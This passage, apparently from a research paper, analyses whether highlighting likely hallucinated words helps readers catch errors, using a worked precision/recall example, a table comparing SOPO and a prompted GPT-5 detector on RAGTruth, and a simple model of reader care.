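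Marking supported facts can mislead people too. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, some with the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights helped them recognise correct answers but made them more likely to accept wrong ones. By contrast, Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting doubtful text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

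Suppose a set of texts contains 100 hallucinated words, and a detector has a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. It flags about 83 words, of which 50 (60%) are hallucinated. A reader therefore checks about 33 words needlessly and gets no warning about the other 50 hallucinated words. The table compares this example with two detectors' results on RAGTruth, treating their character-level scores as word-level scores.

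| Detector | Errors flagged | Words checked needlessly | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% precision, 50% recall | 50 | 33 | 50 |
| SOPO | 60 | 29 | 40 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 71 | 161 | 29 |

If 4% of the words are hallucinated, as in RAGTruth's data-to-text outputs, the 100 errors are spread over 2,500 words. With the first detector, a reader checks 83 flagged words instead of all 2,500. A whole-text warning can't narrow the search this way. But about 2.1% of the unflagged words are still wrong, roughly half the original rate.

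Whether the reader ends up better off depends on how carefully they read the rest. Suppose they would find a share *q* of the errors without help. With highlights, they recognise every flagged error and find a share *u* of the unflagged ones. At 50% recall, they find more errors than before only if

0.5 + 0.5*u* > *q*, or *u* > 2*q* − 1

A reader who would find 40% of the errors unaided finds more with highlights, even if they ignore all the unflagged text, but one who would find 70% must still find at least 40% of the unflagged errors to do as well as before. Highlights are therefore riskier for careful readers. Some translators in the study by Sarti and colleagues noticed that the highlights missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, which avoided the risk but lost any time savings.
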